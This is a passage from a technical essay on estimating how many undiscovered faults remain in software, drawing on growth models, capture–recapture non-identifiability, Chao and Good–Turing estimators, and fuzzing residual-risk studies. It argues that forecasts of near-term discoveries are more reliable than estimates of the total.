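A bigger difficulty, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that the horizontal axis is calendar time and nobody recorded how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. If researchers lost interest in the 1998 code, reports would fall even if plenty of vulnerabilities remained. The counts are also uncertain. When an outside supplier repaired several flaws in one update, Ozment and Schechter often had to count them as a single vulnerability, which they warn may make the supply of vulnerabilities appear to run out faster than it does.

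*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat. In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A dip in repairs could mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were working on them.

The OpenBSD finding has held up over a longer period. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the record to 22 years, added nine years of data for the Firefox browser, and concluded that both become less vulnerable with age. But a new search method can raise the discovery rate again at any point.

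### What separated the successes from the failures

The fits that worked were made after the discovery rate had clearly declined. The estimates for Tandem and OpenBSD were erratic until U fell below −1.645 and much steadier afterwards. The fits to the IBM log, the first 150 failures of System 5 and the early years of OpenBSD were made too early for any model or fitting method to give a reliable estimate.

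A clear decline did not guarantee an accurate estimate. After 14 failures, U was about −1.9 in the Dutch log, but the estimate of 16 failures was far below the eventual 43. U had been only about −0.7 one failure earlier. A single long gap had produced the whole apparent decline, and the short gaps that followed cancelled it. At Tandem, on the rescaled counts, the decline became clear with 32 or more discoveries, and further weeks of testing confirmed it. An analyst can check for this weakness by removing the last gap or week from the log and rerunning the trend test.

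The estimates also depended on stable test conditions. Wood's made sense only when he measured effort in processor time and allowed for the arrival of new code. System 40 probably changed abruptly halfway through its log, which led the model to forecast that the software would be perfect.

System 3 is harder to explain away. After 25 failures U was −4.5, and without the last gap it was still −3.1, so the decline in the failure rate was strong and did not depend on one long gap. The Jelinski–Moranda estimate was 25 faults and the Goel–Okumoto estimate was 26, but 13 more failures followed. These took 53,000 seconds to appear, whereas the first 25 had taken 14,000, so the failure rate had fallen by 86 per cent. It would have fallen to zero if the last few faults had been as easy to find as the first.

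## Faults that are not equally easy to find

The 13 late failures in System 3 suggest that some of its faults were harder to find than others, whereas both models assume that all faults are equally easy to find. In that case, a falling discovery rate may only mean that testers have already found the easy ones.

The estimated total can stay uncertain even with plenty of data if nobody knows how much faults differ in how easy they are to find. Small counts also produce wide confidence intervals, but those narrow as discoveries accumulate, provided the model is right.

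Suppose a program has ten faults, each with a chance of 0.02 per hour of being discovered. Testers can expect to find 8.6 of them in 100 hours. A second program has the same ten faults plus a thousand others, each with a chance of one in a million per hour. Testers can expect to find 8.7 faults in this program, because the thousand rare ones add only 0.1. In nine tests out of ten no rare fault turns up, and the log looks exactly like one from the first program, even though the second program has 1,010 faults and the first has 10.

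Longer testing would eventually separate the two programs, since the first rare fault appears after 1,000 hours on average. If the rare faults were a hundred times rarer, it would take 100,000 hours. However long a test lasts, a program could contain any number of faults too rare to show up in it. Finding more easy faults doesn't help. Testing a program with 500 easy faults for 100 hours would yield over 400 discoveries and a narrow Jelinski–Moranda interval, but we still couldn't tell from the log whether the program also had a thousand rare faults.

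### One log, many possible totals

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, studied models in which each fault has its own discovery rate. Fault i turns up after an exponentially distributed amount of effort with rate λi, independently of the others. The expected number of discoveries by effort t is the sum over all faults of

1 − e^(−λi·t),

and the discovery rate is the sum of λi·e^(−λi·t). If all the λi are equal, this is the Jelinski–Moranda model. If they differ, testers tend to find the easy faults first, so the discovery rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

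The number of faults can even be infinite, if their rates add up to a finite number. For example, if the rates are 0.1 per hour, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time, the total discovery rate starts at 0.2 per hour and there are always more faults to find.

Such patterns have some support from real programs. Miller cites experiments in which Nagel debugged the same program 50 times, starting from the original version each time. This repetition allowed a separate rate to be estimated for each fault, and the rates fell roughly geometrically from one fault to the next. Faults in some IBM software followed an inverse power law instead. But repeated debugging can only measure the rates of faults that turn up at least once.

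Miller also combined several well-known growth models into one family, in which the faults' rates follow a gamma distribution. A shape parameter controls how unequal the rates are. The total number of faults is finite if this parameter is above zero and infinite otherwise. The table compares four curves using parameter values from Miller's plots. With these values, every curve reaches 100 expected discoveries at effort 100.

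| Discovery rates of the faults | Total | Expected by effort 25 | By 50 | By 100 | By 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (Goel–Okumoto) | 123 | 42 | 70 | 100 | 119 |
| Unequal (shape 1) | 180 | 43 | 69 | 100 | 129 |
| More unequal (shape 0.25) | 358 | 43 | 69 | 100 | 133 |
| Most unequal (shape 0) | infinite | 44 | 69 | 100 | 136 |

Up to effort 100, the curves never differ by more than about three discoveries. By chance alone, the number found in the first half of the test varies with a standard deviation of four to five. It is therefore impossible to tell from a log of 100 discoveries whether the total is 123, 358 or infinite. By a rough calculation, telling the last two rows apart would take at least ten thousand discoveries over the same stretch of effort. Miller concluded that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite totals when the data cover a finite interval.

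A tester who knew the exact expected discovery curve could in theory work out every fault's rate, because no two sets of rates produce the same curve. But a tester has only one log, and its counts vary randomly around that curve.

Choosing the best-fitting model does not solve the problem. Miller proved that, when the parameters are unknown, a single log is not enough to tell whether it came from a Jelinski–Moranda or a Goel–Okumoto process. At hour 100 of the five-fault example, these two models gave totals of 6 and 23.

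Forecasts from curves that fit the same data can also diverge quickly. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, simulated a log of about 50 failures occurring at a constant rate and compared it with two curves, a straight line and one that bent gently downwards. The data differed from each curve by at least as much as the curves differed from each other, so both would probably have passed a statistical test. For the next 100 units of time, the straight line predicts 50 failures and the other curve about 27.

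### The same problem in counting animals

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping on several occasions and recording how many animals they catch once, twice and so on. The animals they never catch correspond to undiscovered faults. Some animals are harder to catch than others, so biologists often assume that the capture probabilities follow a particular distribution. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that different reasonable distributions can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. Larger samples do not solve this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

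Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) responded in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the population size is identifiable if the analyst assumes that the distribution of capture probabilities belongs to a suitable family. In one such family, the animals fall into two groups, each with its own capture probability, and this requires at least four trapping occasions. Another is the beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which requires at least three.

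Link's reply, printed with their article, gives an example with four trapping occasions. In one population, three quarters of the animals have a capture probability of 1/4 and the rest have 3/4. In the other, the probabilities follow a particular beta distribution. In both populations, the numbers of animals caught once, twice, three times and four times are exactly in the ratio 28:18:12:7. But trapping catches 76 per cent of the first population and only 51 per cent of the second. If biologists catch 650 animals, they would estimate a population of about 853 under the first model and about 1,280 under the second. Catching 650,000 animals would not help them choose between the models, because the ratio would be the same under both.

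Holzmann and colleagues are right that each family gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on which family the analyst picks. The Goel–Okumoto model has the same limitation. It gives a finite total for many logs because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and an analyst can rarely confirm that from a log.

Some biologists say they are estimating only the observable part of the population, which excludes animals that nobody could ever catch but includes those that are merely hard to catch. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, shows that the hard-to-catch animals cause the same problem. In one example, every animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught over six occasions. Two distributions of capture probability predict identical data, but one implies 22 unseen animals for every 100 caught and the other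 implies 15.

### Why only a lower limit is possible

When all faults are equally easy to find, a valid upper limit on the total must usually be infinite if the discovery rate is constant, but it can be finite if the rate clearly declines. If some faults may be much harder to find than others, no decline is enough to justify a finite limit. Testing the ten-fault program produces practically the same logs as testing one with a thousand, a million or a billion extra faults, provided that the extra faults are hard enough to find. A valid 95 per cent upper limit must therefore be infinite in about 95 per cent of tests of the ten-fault program, even if testers have found all ten faults.

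Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, proved a related result for samples of species, genes or other classes, where the analyst knows how often each observed class appeared. They treated the classes' detection rates as random draws from an unknown distribution. A bound they cite implies that a valid 95 per cent upper limit must be infinite at least 70 per cent of the time when a sample reveals 39 per cent of the classes, and at least 43 per cent of the time when it reveals 63 per cent. These percentages hold for any number of classes. They also apply to discovery logs, because the times of first discoveries contain no more information about the total than full counts of repeats do.

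Mao and Lindsay quote the statistician I. J. Good, who had made the same point informally. He thought one could usually estimate only a lower bound on the number of species, because there could nearly always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

The best-known lower bound is Chao's. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace it to a 1987 paper on capture–recapture. It needs only the number of classes observed, n, the number seen exactly once, f1, and the number seen exactly twice, f2. The estimated bound on the total is

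n + f1²/(2·f2).

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* gives a short derivation of a lower bound on the expected number of unseen faults. If a fault causes μ failures on average during the test, its chances of causing none, one or two are e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and μ²e^(−μ)/2. Adding these over all faults gives the expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number never seen is at least the square of the expected number seen once, divided by twice the expected number seen twice. This bound is exact if all faults are equally easy to find, and too low otherwise.

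Mao and Lindsay's sample of gene fragments contained 1,825 genes, 1,434 of them seen once and 253 seen twice. Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 4,064 unseen genes, or 5,889 genes in all. Using the numbers seen three and four times as well raises the bound on the total to about 7,000, but such refinements also increase the sampling error. Because the bound is itself an estimate, Mao and Lindsay also calculated a conservative 95 per cent lower confidence limit of about 4,395 genes.

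To use Chao's bound, software testers have to count repeated failures from the same fault, which a discovery log leaves out. In the program with ten easy faults and a thousand rare ones, average counts after 100 hours would give a lower bound of about 10.2 faults, which is correct but far below the actual total of 1,010.

Statisticians disagree about how discouraging this is. Link concluded that, without strong assumptions, the capture counts reveal essentially nothing about the number of unseen animals. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) called this conclusion "over-pessimistic". In one real data set, 187 people appeared once, 56 twice and 28 three times. Models with two groups of people fit these counts exactly with 209, 234, 263 or 297 people unseen, so the data cannot determine the true number. But the data still give a lower bound, which by Chao's method, adjusted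 for three capture occasions, is 208 unseen people. Mao illustrates the use of a lower bound with a city that has observed 20,000 drug users. Knowing with 95 per cent confidence that there are at least 30,000 would help the city plan services.

Mao's point is fair, but less helpful for deciding when to stop testing. A high lower bound is a good reason to keep testing, but many faults may remain even when the bound is low. More data would not necessarily close the gap between the bound and the true number. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that one likelihood-based estimate of the unseen fraction converges to the sharpest lower bound that the data can support, which may be well below the true fraction.

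### Assuming only a smooth decline

An analyst can also fit a curve without choosing a distribution for the faults' rates. In all of Miller's models, the discovery rate is completely monotone, which means that it falls, the fall slows down, and the higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Miller proved that practically every curve of this kind can arise from some collection of faults, so the analyst can require this shape and assume little else.

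Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, includes a method of this kind developed with Ariela Sofer. It has three steps:

1. Divide the test into equal periods and estimate the cumulative number of discoveries at the end of each.
2. Find the closest sequence of values that satisfies the shape conditions, usually up to the third or fourth order.
3. Calculate the highest and lowest ways of continuing that sequence without breaking the conditions.

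The lowest continuation flattens out, as if the faults had run out. The highest eventually follows a straight line, which may keep rising forever. The method can therefore put an upper limit on the number of discoveries expected in a given amount of further testing, but usually not on the total number of faults.

The falling rate alone gives a simpler ceiling on future discoveries, because they cannot come faster on average than they do now. In the invented ten-fault log, the fitted rate at hour 100 is about 0.033 per hour. If that is right, testers should expect at most 3.3 more discoveries in the next 100 hours and at most 33 in the next 1,000. The ceiling grows without limit as the period gets longer.

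Sofer and Miller tested their method on simulated logs from 16 different processes, each with 40 expected discoveries. They used it to predict how many more discoveries there would be if testing continued for another quarter as long. The method was usually more accurate than fitting the wrong formula. For one process whose discovery rate fell slowly, the true expected number was 3.8. The method predicted 4.5 on average, while the Goel–Okumoto curve predicted 1.4.

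The range between the lowest and highest continuations was much less reliable. Depending on the process, it contained the true expected number in only 6 to 40 per cent of the logs. In many logs the two continuations were identical, so the range had no width. The range covers the possible continuations of one fitted curve and does not allow for error in the fit.

### When very rare faults matter

Faults that almost never cause a failure add little harm if every failure does about the same harm and customers use the program in the same way as testers. In the program with 1,010 faults, the easy faults left after 100 hours of testing cause a failure about every 37 hours on average, while the thousand rare ones together cause one every 1,000 hours.

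Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, limit how much any one fault can add to the failure rate. A fault with rate λ is still present after t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate after that time. This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), or about 0.37/t. After 100 hours, no single fault can add more than about 0.0037 failures per hour on average. The limit exists because testers have probably already found the faults with higher rates, and those with much lower rates rarely cause failures.

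For N faults the combined limit is N/(e·t), so applying it to a whole program still requires an estimate of N. The limit also assumes that testers repair each fault when it appears and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit on three programs with 31 known faults between them, and most of the observed times to failure were at least as long as the limit predicted.

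This reasoning does not justify ignoring rare faults when a single failure could be catastrophic. Miller's 1988 report discusses flight-control software, for which the target is about one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours over its lifetime, so even a fault that rare has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure. Testers would need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years, to be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below the target.

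Evidence that a program has no rare faults accumulates slowly, largely regardless of how confident we were in the program beforehand. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a program contains a fault that causes one failure in a million runs, and it has no other faults. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the chance that it contains the fault is still 0.9 per cent, and after a million it is 0.4 per cent.

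Rare faults also matter when someone is looking for them. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that when a program enters a new mode of use, it has effectively no earlier running time in that mode, so their limit starts again. An attacker can cause this by choosing inputs that ordinary use almost never produces. A fault that testers would meet once in a million hours might then take much less time to find. If a program has a thousand such faults, an attacker may need only one of them to get in.

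## Estimates that can replace the total

Evaluators cannot use a log of discoveries to put an upper limit on the number of faults too rare to have turned up. To get a usable estimate of the total, they can add information from outside the log, such as how quickly testers found faults in an earlier project. They can instead estimate something that depends less on the rarest faults, such as how many new faults the next week of testing will reveal.

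### Borrowing the rate from another project

The Goel–Okumoto fit is unstable because a single log has to determine both a and b. If b, the chance per hour of finding a given fault, comes from elsewhere, only the total is left to estimate, and

a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)).

This estimate is finite for every log, even when the discoveries came late. *Software reliability prediction incorporating information from a similar project* (Xie, Hong and Wohlin, 1999) proposed taking the missing information from a comparable project. *Early software reliability prediction with extended ANN model* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual version, which assumes that two similar projects have the same failure rate. The paper's variant instead trains a neural network on the earlier project's failure data.

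The table shows four borrowed rates applied to the five-fault example. The ordinary fit to that example gave no total at hour 88, then gave totals of 23, 7 and 185.

| Borrowed b, per hour | Total at hour 88 | Hour 100 | Hour 120 | Hour 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.005 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 59 | 53 | 44 | 53 |

The estimates in each row are steady, but at hour 100 the bottom estimate is about nine times the top one. It is hard to choose between the four rates from the log, because their likelihoods at hour 100 are 0.54, 0.89, 0.99 and nearly 1 times the maximum.

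Fixing b also makes the confidence interval finite. With b fixed at 0.01, the 95 per cent interval for a at hour 100 runs from 2.6 to 18. This interval accounts for chance in the number of discoveries but not for the inevitable error in the borrowed rate.

Wood's Tandem releases allow a rough test of the idea. In Release 1, testing found 100 of the 134 faults known after a year, or 75 per cent. If testing found the same share in the later releases, dividing their test counts by 0.75 predicts 82 faults for Release 3 and 56 for Release 4. The fitted curves predicted 84 and 52, and 81 and 51 were known a year later. For Release 2, which was little used, the 75 per cent share predicts 161 faults and the curve 184, but 128 were known.

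The share borrowed from an earlier release did about as well as the curves, without using the discovery times. But it works only if the organisation tests each release about equally thoroughly and has a record of how an earlier release fared with customers, which a team testing a new kind of product lacks.

### Starting from a prior distribution

A prior distribution is less rigid than a single borrowed value. Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian method uses gamma distributions, a flexible family for positive quantities, as priors for the initial discovery rate and the drop in that rate at each repair. Experience with earlier projects could determine both priors, but they found such knowledge hard to put into numbers, and in practice they gave every value equal weight.

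With these flat priors, the probability that no faults remain is 20 per cent just after the fifth discovery in the five-fault log. It rises during the quiet spell that follows, reaching 40 per cent by hour 120, which is more sensible than the maximum likelihood estimate of zero remaining faults at that point. After the discovery at hour 121, the probability falls back to 19 per cent.

Yet the log at hour 88 shows no slowdown, so the 20 per cent depends heavily on the priors. For a given initial rate, giving every size of drop equal weight means giving a total of N faults a weight proportional to 1/N². Under this prior, a program is a hundred times less likely to have 100 faults than ten, which few testers would knowingly assume.

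Littlewood and Sofer blamed their model's remaining optimism on the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. When faults differ, the failure rate levels off, and a straight line through the early part drops too low. Their evidence was that the estimated initial rate kept falling as they added data, in every Musa log they had analysed. The initial rate is fixed, so its estimate should not drift in one direction as data are added, and such a drift is a useful warning sign in other logs too.

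Joe and Reid's harmonic-mean estimate needs no prior. From hour 88 to hour 121 it is twice the number of discoveries, 10 and then 12, because the likelihood interval has no upper end.

### From a fault count to a failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the average failure rate is N/(e·t) for N faults after t hours of use. It uses no failure times, so it also relies on outside knowledge for N, such as typical numbers of faults per line of code.

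An error in N matters less here than it would in a prediction of the total, because the limit keeps falling as the program is used. The limit can still be far too high. For the earlier program with ten easy faults and a thousand very rare ones, the limit after 100 hours is 3.7 failures per hour, while the true average is 0.028. Setting N to 10, which ignores the rare faults, gives a limit of 0.037.

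Bishop and Bloomfield tested the limit on two of Musa's logs and on the TROPICO telephone switch, setting N at about one and a half times the number of known faults. The switch sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the limit required. Long-term results were broadly consistent with the theory, although some observed times fell below the predicted minimum. Bishop and Bloomfield suspected that these shorter times came from changes in how people used the software, such as new installations that ran code the earlier ones had not.

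They showed that the exaggeration depends on how much the faults' rates differ. The limit is close to the truth only if all faults have the same rate and t is the worst possible moment for that rate. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. Adding a measured initial failure rate typically made the limit three to five times less pessimistic over the long term. The switch's failure rate fell from about one a day to about one a year, and this version predicted the fall to within a factor of three.

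Slow diagnosis weakens the limit, which becomes roughly d times as high if a fault has to cause d failures before debuggers identify it.

Even so, a limit of this kind can apply further into the future than a fitted curve. Bishop and Bloomfield thought that growth models tend to work over the short term but have little predictive power over periods many times longer than the data cover.

### Forecasting the next stretch of testing

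*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?". For software, these are the number of bugs that exist and the number that will be found in a given period. The same Goel–Okumoto fits that give such erratic estimates of the first number give much more stable estimates of the second.

| Hour of the fit | Estimated total | Current discovery rate, per hour | Forecast for the next 20 hours |
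|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | none | 0.057 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 23 | 0.044 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 7 | 0.021 | 0.4 |
| 121 | 185 | 0.049 | 1.0 |
| 140 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.5 |

Between hours 100 and 121, the estimated total ranges from 7 to 185, a factor of 26. The estimated current discovery rate, ab·e^(−bT), ranges only from about 0.02 to 0.05 per hour, and the forecast from about 0.4 to 1.0 discoveries. Even at hour 88, when the fit has no finite total, it approaches a constant discovery rate that is still usable.

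Fits with very different totals diverge slowly, so the difference matters little over 20 hours. A forecast for the next 1,000 hours would bring back much of the instability. It would be about 2 discoveries if made at hour 120 and about 43 if made at hour 121.

The forecast is steady but imprecise. When the rate has barely fallen, the standard error of the current rate is roughly 2/√n of the rate itself, where n is the number of discoveries, or about 90 per cent with five discoveries. Chance adds more uncertainty, because if the expected number of faults in the next 20 hours is 0.9, testers will find none about 40 per cent of the time and two or more about 23 per cent of the time. A manager can still conclude that those 20 hours will probably yield at most two faults, which is enough to plan next week's repairs.

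### Ceilings on the discovery rate

Suppose that testing has found nothing at all. No growth model can be fitted, but the discovery rate still has an upper limit. If undiscovered faults turn up at a combined rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, so with 95 per cent confidence

λ < 3/T.

After 100 hours without a discovery, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.03 per hour, or one fault every 33 hours. The same rule applies to separate runs, so after 300 clean runs the chance of a discovery on the next run is below about 1 per cent. Getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, which explains the figure of 4.6 billion failure-free hours for flight-control software.

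This limit holds regardless of how many faults there are or how much they differ. But it never reaches zero, and it applies only to further testing that resembles what has already been done.

A similar upper limit applies to the current discovery rate when a test has found some faults, provided that the rate has not risen during the test. The current rate is then no higher than the average rate so far, so an upper limit on the average also applies to the current rate. If the test has found five faults, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is 10.5, because a test that finds 10.5 faults on average would find five or fewer only 5 per cent of the time.

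| Discoveries in T hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% ceiling on the rate, times T | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 17.0 |

At hour 100 of the running example, the ceiling is therefore 0.105 discoveries per hour. If testing continues in the same way, it will yield on average at most 2.1 more discoveries in the next 20 hours and at most 10.5 in the next 100. Very rare faults are the reason the 95 per cent interval for the total had no upper end at that point, but they hardly affect the ceiling because they add almost nothing to the discovery rate.

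### Using repeat sightings

Testers who record every sighting of a fault, including repeats, can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

f1/n,

where n is the number of observations and f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once, known as singletons. Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

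The reasoning is to treat each observation in turn as if it had come last. It would then have been new only if it was a singleton, meaning that its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample. The share of observations that would have been new is therefore f1/n.

If kind i has probability p_i, the expected number of singletons in n observations is the sum of n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. The nth observation can only lower the missing mass, so on average the estimate is slightly too high.

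Suppose beta testers file 200 failure reports that trace to 12 faults. Five faults appear once, three appear twice, and the other four account for 189 reports. The estimated probability that the next report reveals a new fault is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. If faults appear independently, the standard error is about √(f1 + 2·f2)/n, where f1 and f2 are the numbers of faults seen exactly once and exactly twice in n reports. Here it is 1.7 percentage points, so the true probability could easily be 5 per cent.

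When effort is measured in hours, dividing the number of singletons by T instead estimates the combined rate of the undiscovered faults. The program with 1,010 faults shows the advantage over estimating a total. After 100 hours, it would have 2.8 singletons on average, or 0.028 per hour. That is exactly the average combined rate of the faults still hidden, even though the sample contains almost no trace of the thousand rare faults.

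An ordinary discovery log lacks the data needed for this formula, as it does for Chao's bound. If debuggers repair each fault as soon as it appears, every fault is a singleton, and the formula gives only the average discovery rate so far. At hour 100 of the running example, that rate is 0.05 faults per hour.

Public archives often have the same gap. Shape of Code's *Predicting reports of new faults by counting past reports* (2026), a blog post, notes that researchers asked for their data commonly reply that they did not record duplicates. Only about 7 per cent of reports for the KDE desktop software were duplicates. At that rate, at least 86 per cent of the reports would be singletons. Good–Turing would then give the next report at least an 86 per cent chance of being new, but that figure mostly reflects how people file reports.

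Shape of Code tried to infer how close testing was to the end from the number of repeats between one new fault and the next, but concluded that this number varies too much to put a reliable bound on the total. With 50 of 100 faults found, and rates drawn from an exponential distribution, its formulas give an average of three repeats with a standard deviation of 3.6.

### A week of fuzzing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied Good–Turing estimation to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. He treated each path an input can take through the code as a species. A crash on a new path would count as a new species, so the chance of finding any new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding the first crash.

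He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had exercised 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been exercised exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

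By default, the fuzzer displays the time since the last discovery. This was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, so discoveries appeared to be speeding up. Böhme found that estimates based on this gap could swing by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds, whereas the Good–Turing estimate changed smoothly.

The later results support the estimates based on the discovery rate. If the rate at 12 hours had continued, the fuzzer would have found about 430 new paths in the next 12 hours, but it found about 150. The rate at 24 hours implied at most about 650 over the remaining six days, and the fuzzer found about 300. Estimates of the total did less well. Chao's method gave about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. The second estimate was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

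A simpler method gives a tighter limit on the chance of a crash, which was the original question. The campaign had seen no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, so if the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would put that chance below 0.024 in a million, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The limit based on new paths is looser whenever there are more than three singletons. It becomes useful when the chance of a crash changes during the campaign, because past inputs without crashes are then a poor guide to future ones.

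### Users, clusters and testers that learn

The meaning of the missing mass depends on where the observations come from. A fuzzer's estimate applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like those of real users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply the same formula to beta testers. If each observation is a real user's encounter with a defect, f1/n estimates the probability that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has reported. They argue that a release decision should be based on this probability, since ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

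The title calls the estimate an upper bound, but this holds only on average. In their simulation, a program has 20 equally likely defects. With 25 encounters, the estimate averages 0.293 and the true missing mass 0.277, but the estimate is too low in 47 per cent of samples. It is too low in 43 per cent of samples with 50 encounters, and in 11 per cent with 100.

A company that released its software whenever f1/n fell below the risk it tolerated would therefore often exceed that risk if its beta test was small. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and cite published inequalities that add a margin for the noise. Without a margin, the estimate is zero whenever every defect in the sample has appeared at least twice.

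They also consider defects hidden behind other defects. Users can reach a hidden defect only by getting past the one in front of it, so the hidden defect adds no risk until developers fix the first one. If developers fix a crash on the sign-in screen that stopped 30 per cent of users, those users go on to parts of the program that the old reports barely cover. The estimate describes the program as it was when users filed the reports, so a major repair requires new data.

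Clusters of discoveries cause an error in the other direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch of the code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n jumps from 0.04 to 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this correction cut the median error to a fifth. Testers who used the old estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much testing as those who used the corrected one.

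Testing tools that learn from what they find are a more dangerous problem. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that revealed something new and generate variations of them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to be orders of magnitude longer. Böhme had expected in 2018 that this bias would shrink as discoveries slowed. The 2021 paper also introduces new estimators that account for the learning.

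The 3/T rule and the ceilings in the table share the weak assumption that the search does not improve. This is a problem for human testers as well as fuzzers, because people also learn where to look.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Missing mass concerns a single further observation, and the total concerns unlimited further observations. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, studied what is possible in between. They start with the naturalist Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the 1940s and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin later showed that the expected number of new species is estimated by

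r·f1 − r²·f2 + r³·f3 − …,

where r is the further effort divided by the effort so far. For two more years r is 1, and 118 − 74 + 44 − … comes to 75.

The first term is the Good–Turing rate applied to all of the new effort. The other terms correct for the fall in that rate as fewer species remain to be found. If species appear independently, the standard error of the forecast for a doubled effort is the square root of the total number of species found by the end. That is about 23 for the 435 species in the table plus 75 new ones, and about 2.4 for a tester who has found five faults and forecasts one more.

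The formula breaks down beyond a doubling because the powers of r grow quickly. For four more years of trapping, r is 2, and the formula gives an estimate of 8,388 new species from the 15 frequencies in Corbet's table. Leaving out the last frequency changes the estimate to −188,220.

Orlitsky and colleagues reduced these swings by giving the later terms less and less weight. They proved that their estimates work for r up to a multiple of log n, and that no method can do better for every possible distribution. Since log n² is twice log n, a tester who wants to double r must square the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million.

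Even this guarantee is weak for software testing because it limits the error only relative to the number of future runs, most of which reveal nothing new. For a million past runs and two million future ones, it allows an error of about 26,000 discoveries, up to a constant factor. Real errors are usually far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't help someone who expects only a handful of discoveries.

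Böhme reports the usual advice to extrapolate to no more than twice the current sample. His own forecasts of how much of the code a fuzzer would reach were sometimes accurate much further out. One minute into a campaign, the forecast for the tenth minute was 71.5 per cent, and the fuzzer reached 70.5. But a forecast that extended only 50 per cent beyond the data missed badly. At the tenth minute, the forecast for the fifteenth was 71.7 per cent, and the fuzzer reached 83.3 because it had found a way into a new part of the program.

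Any forecast beyond the logarithmic range needs an assumption about the rare kinds. Eriksson, like others before, assumes that their frequencies follow a power law. The estimate of new kinds is then

S·((1 + r)^α − 1),

where S is the number of kinds found so far and α is the share of them seen exactly once. For the 12 faults in the beta-test example, α is 5/12. Nine times as much further testing would reveal about 19 more faults, and 99 times as much about 70 more. The forecast keeps rising for ever, because the power law implies an infinite supply.

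According to Orlitsky and colleagues, every method that estimates a finite total with a guarantee instead requires the analyst to know a minimum probability for all kinds. For a tester, that means knowing in advance how rare the rarest fault can be.

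## What a pre-deployment evaluation records

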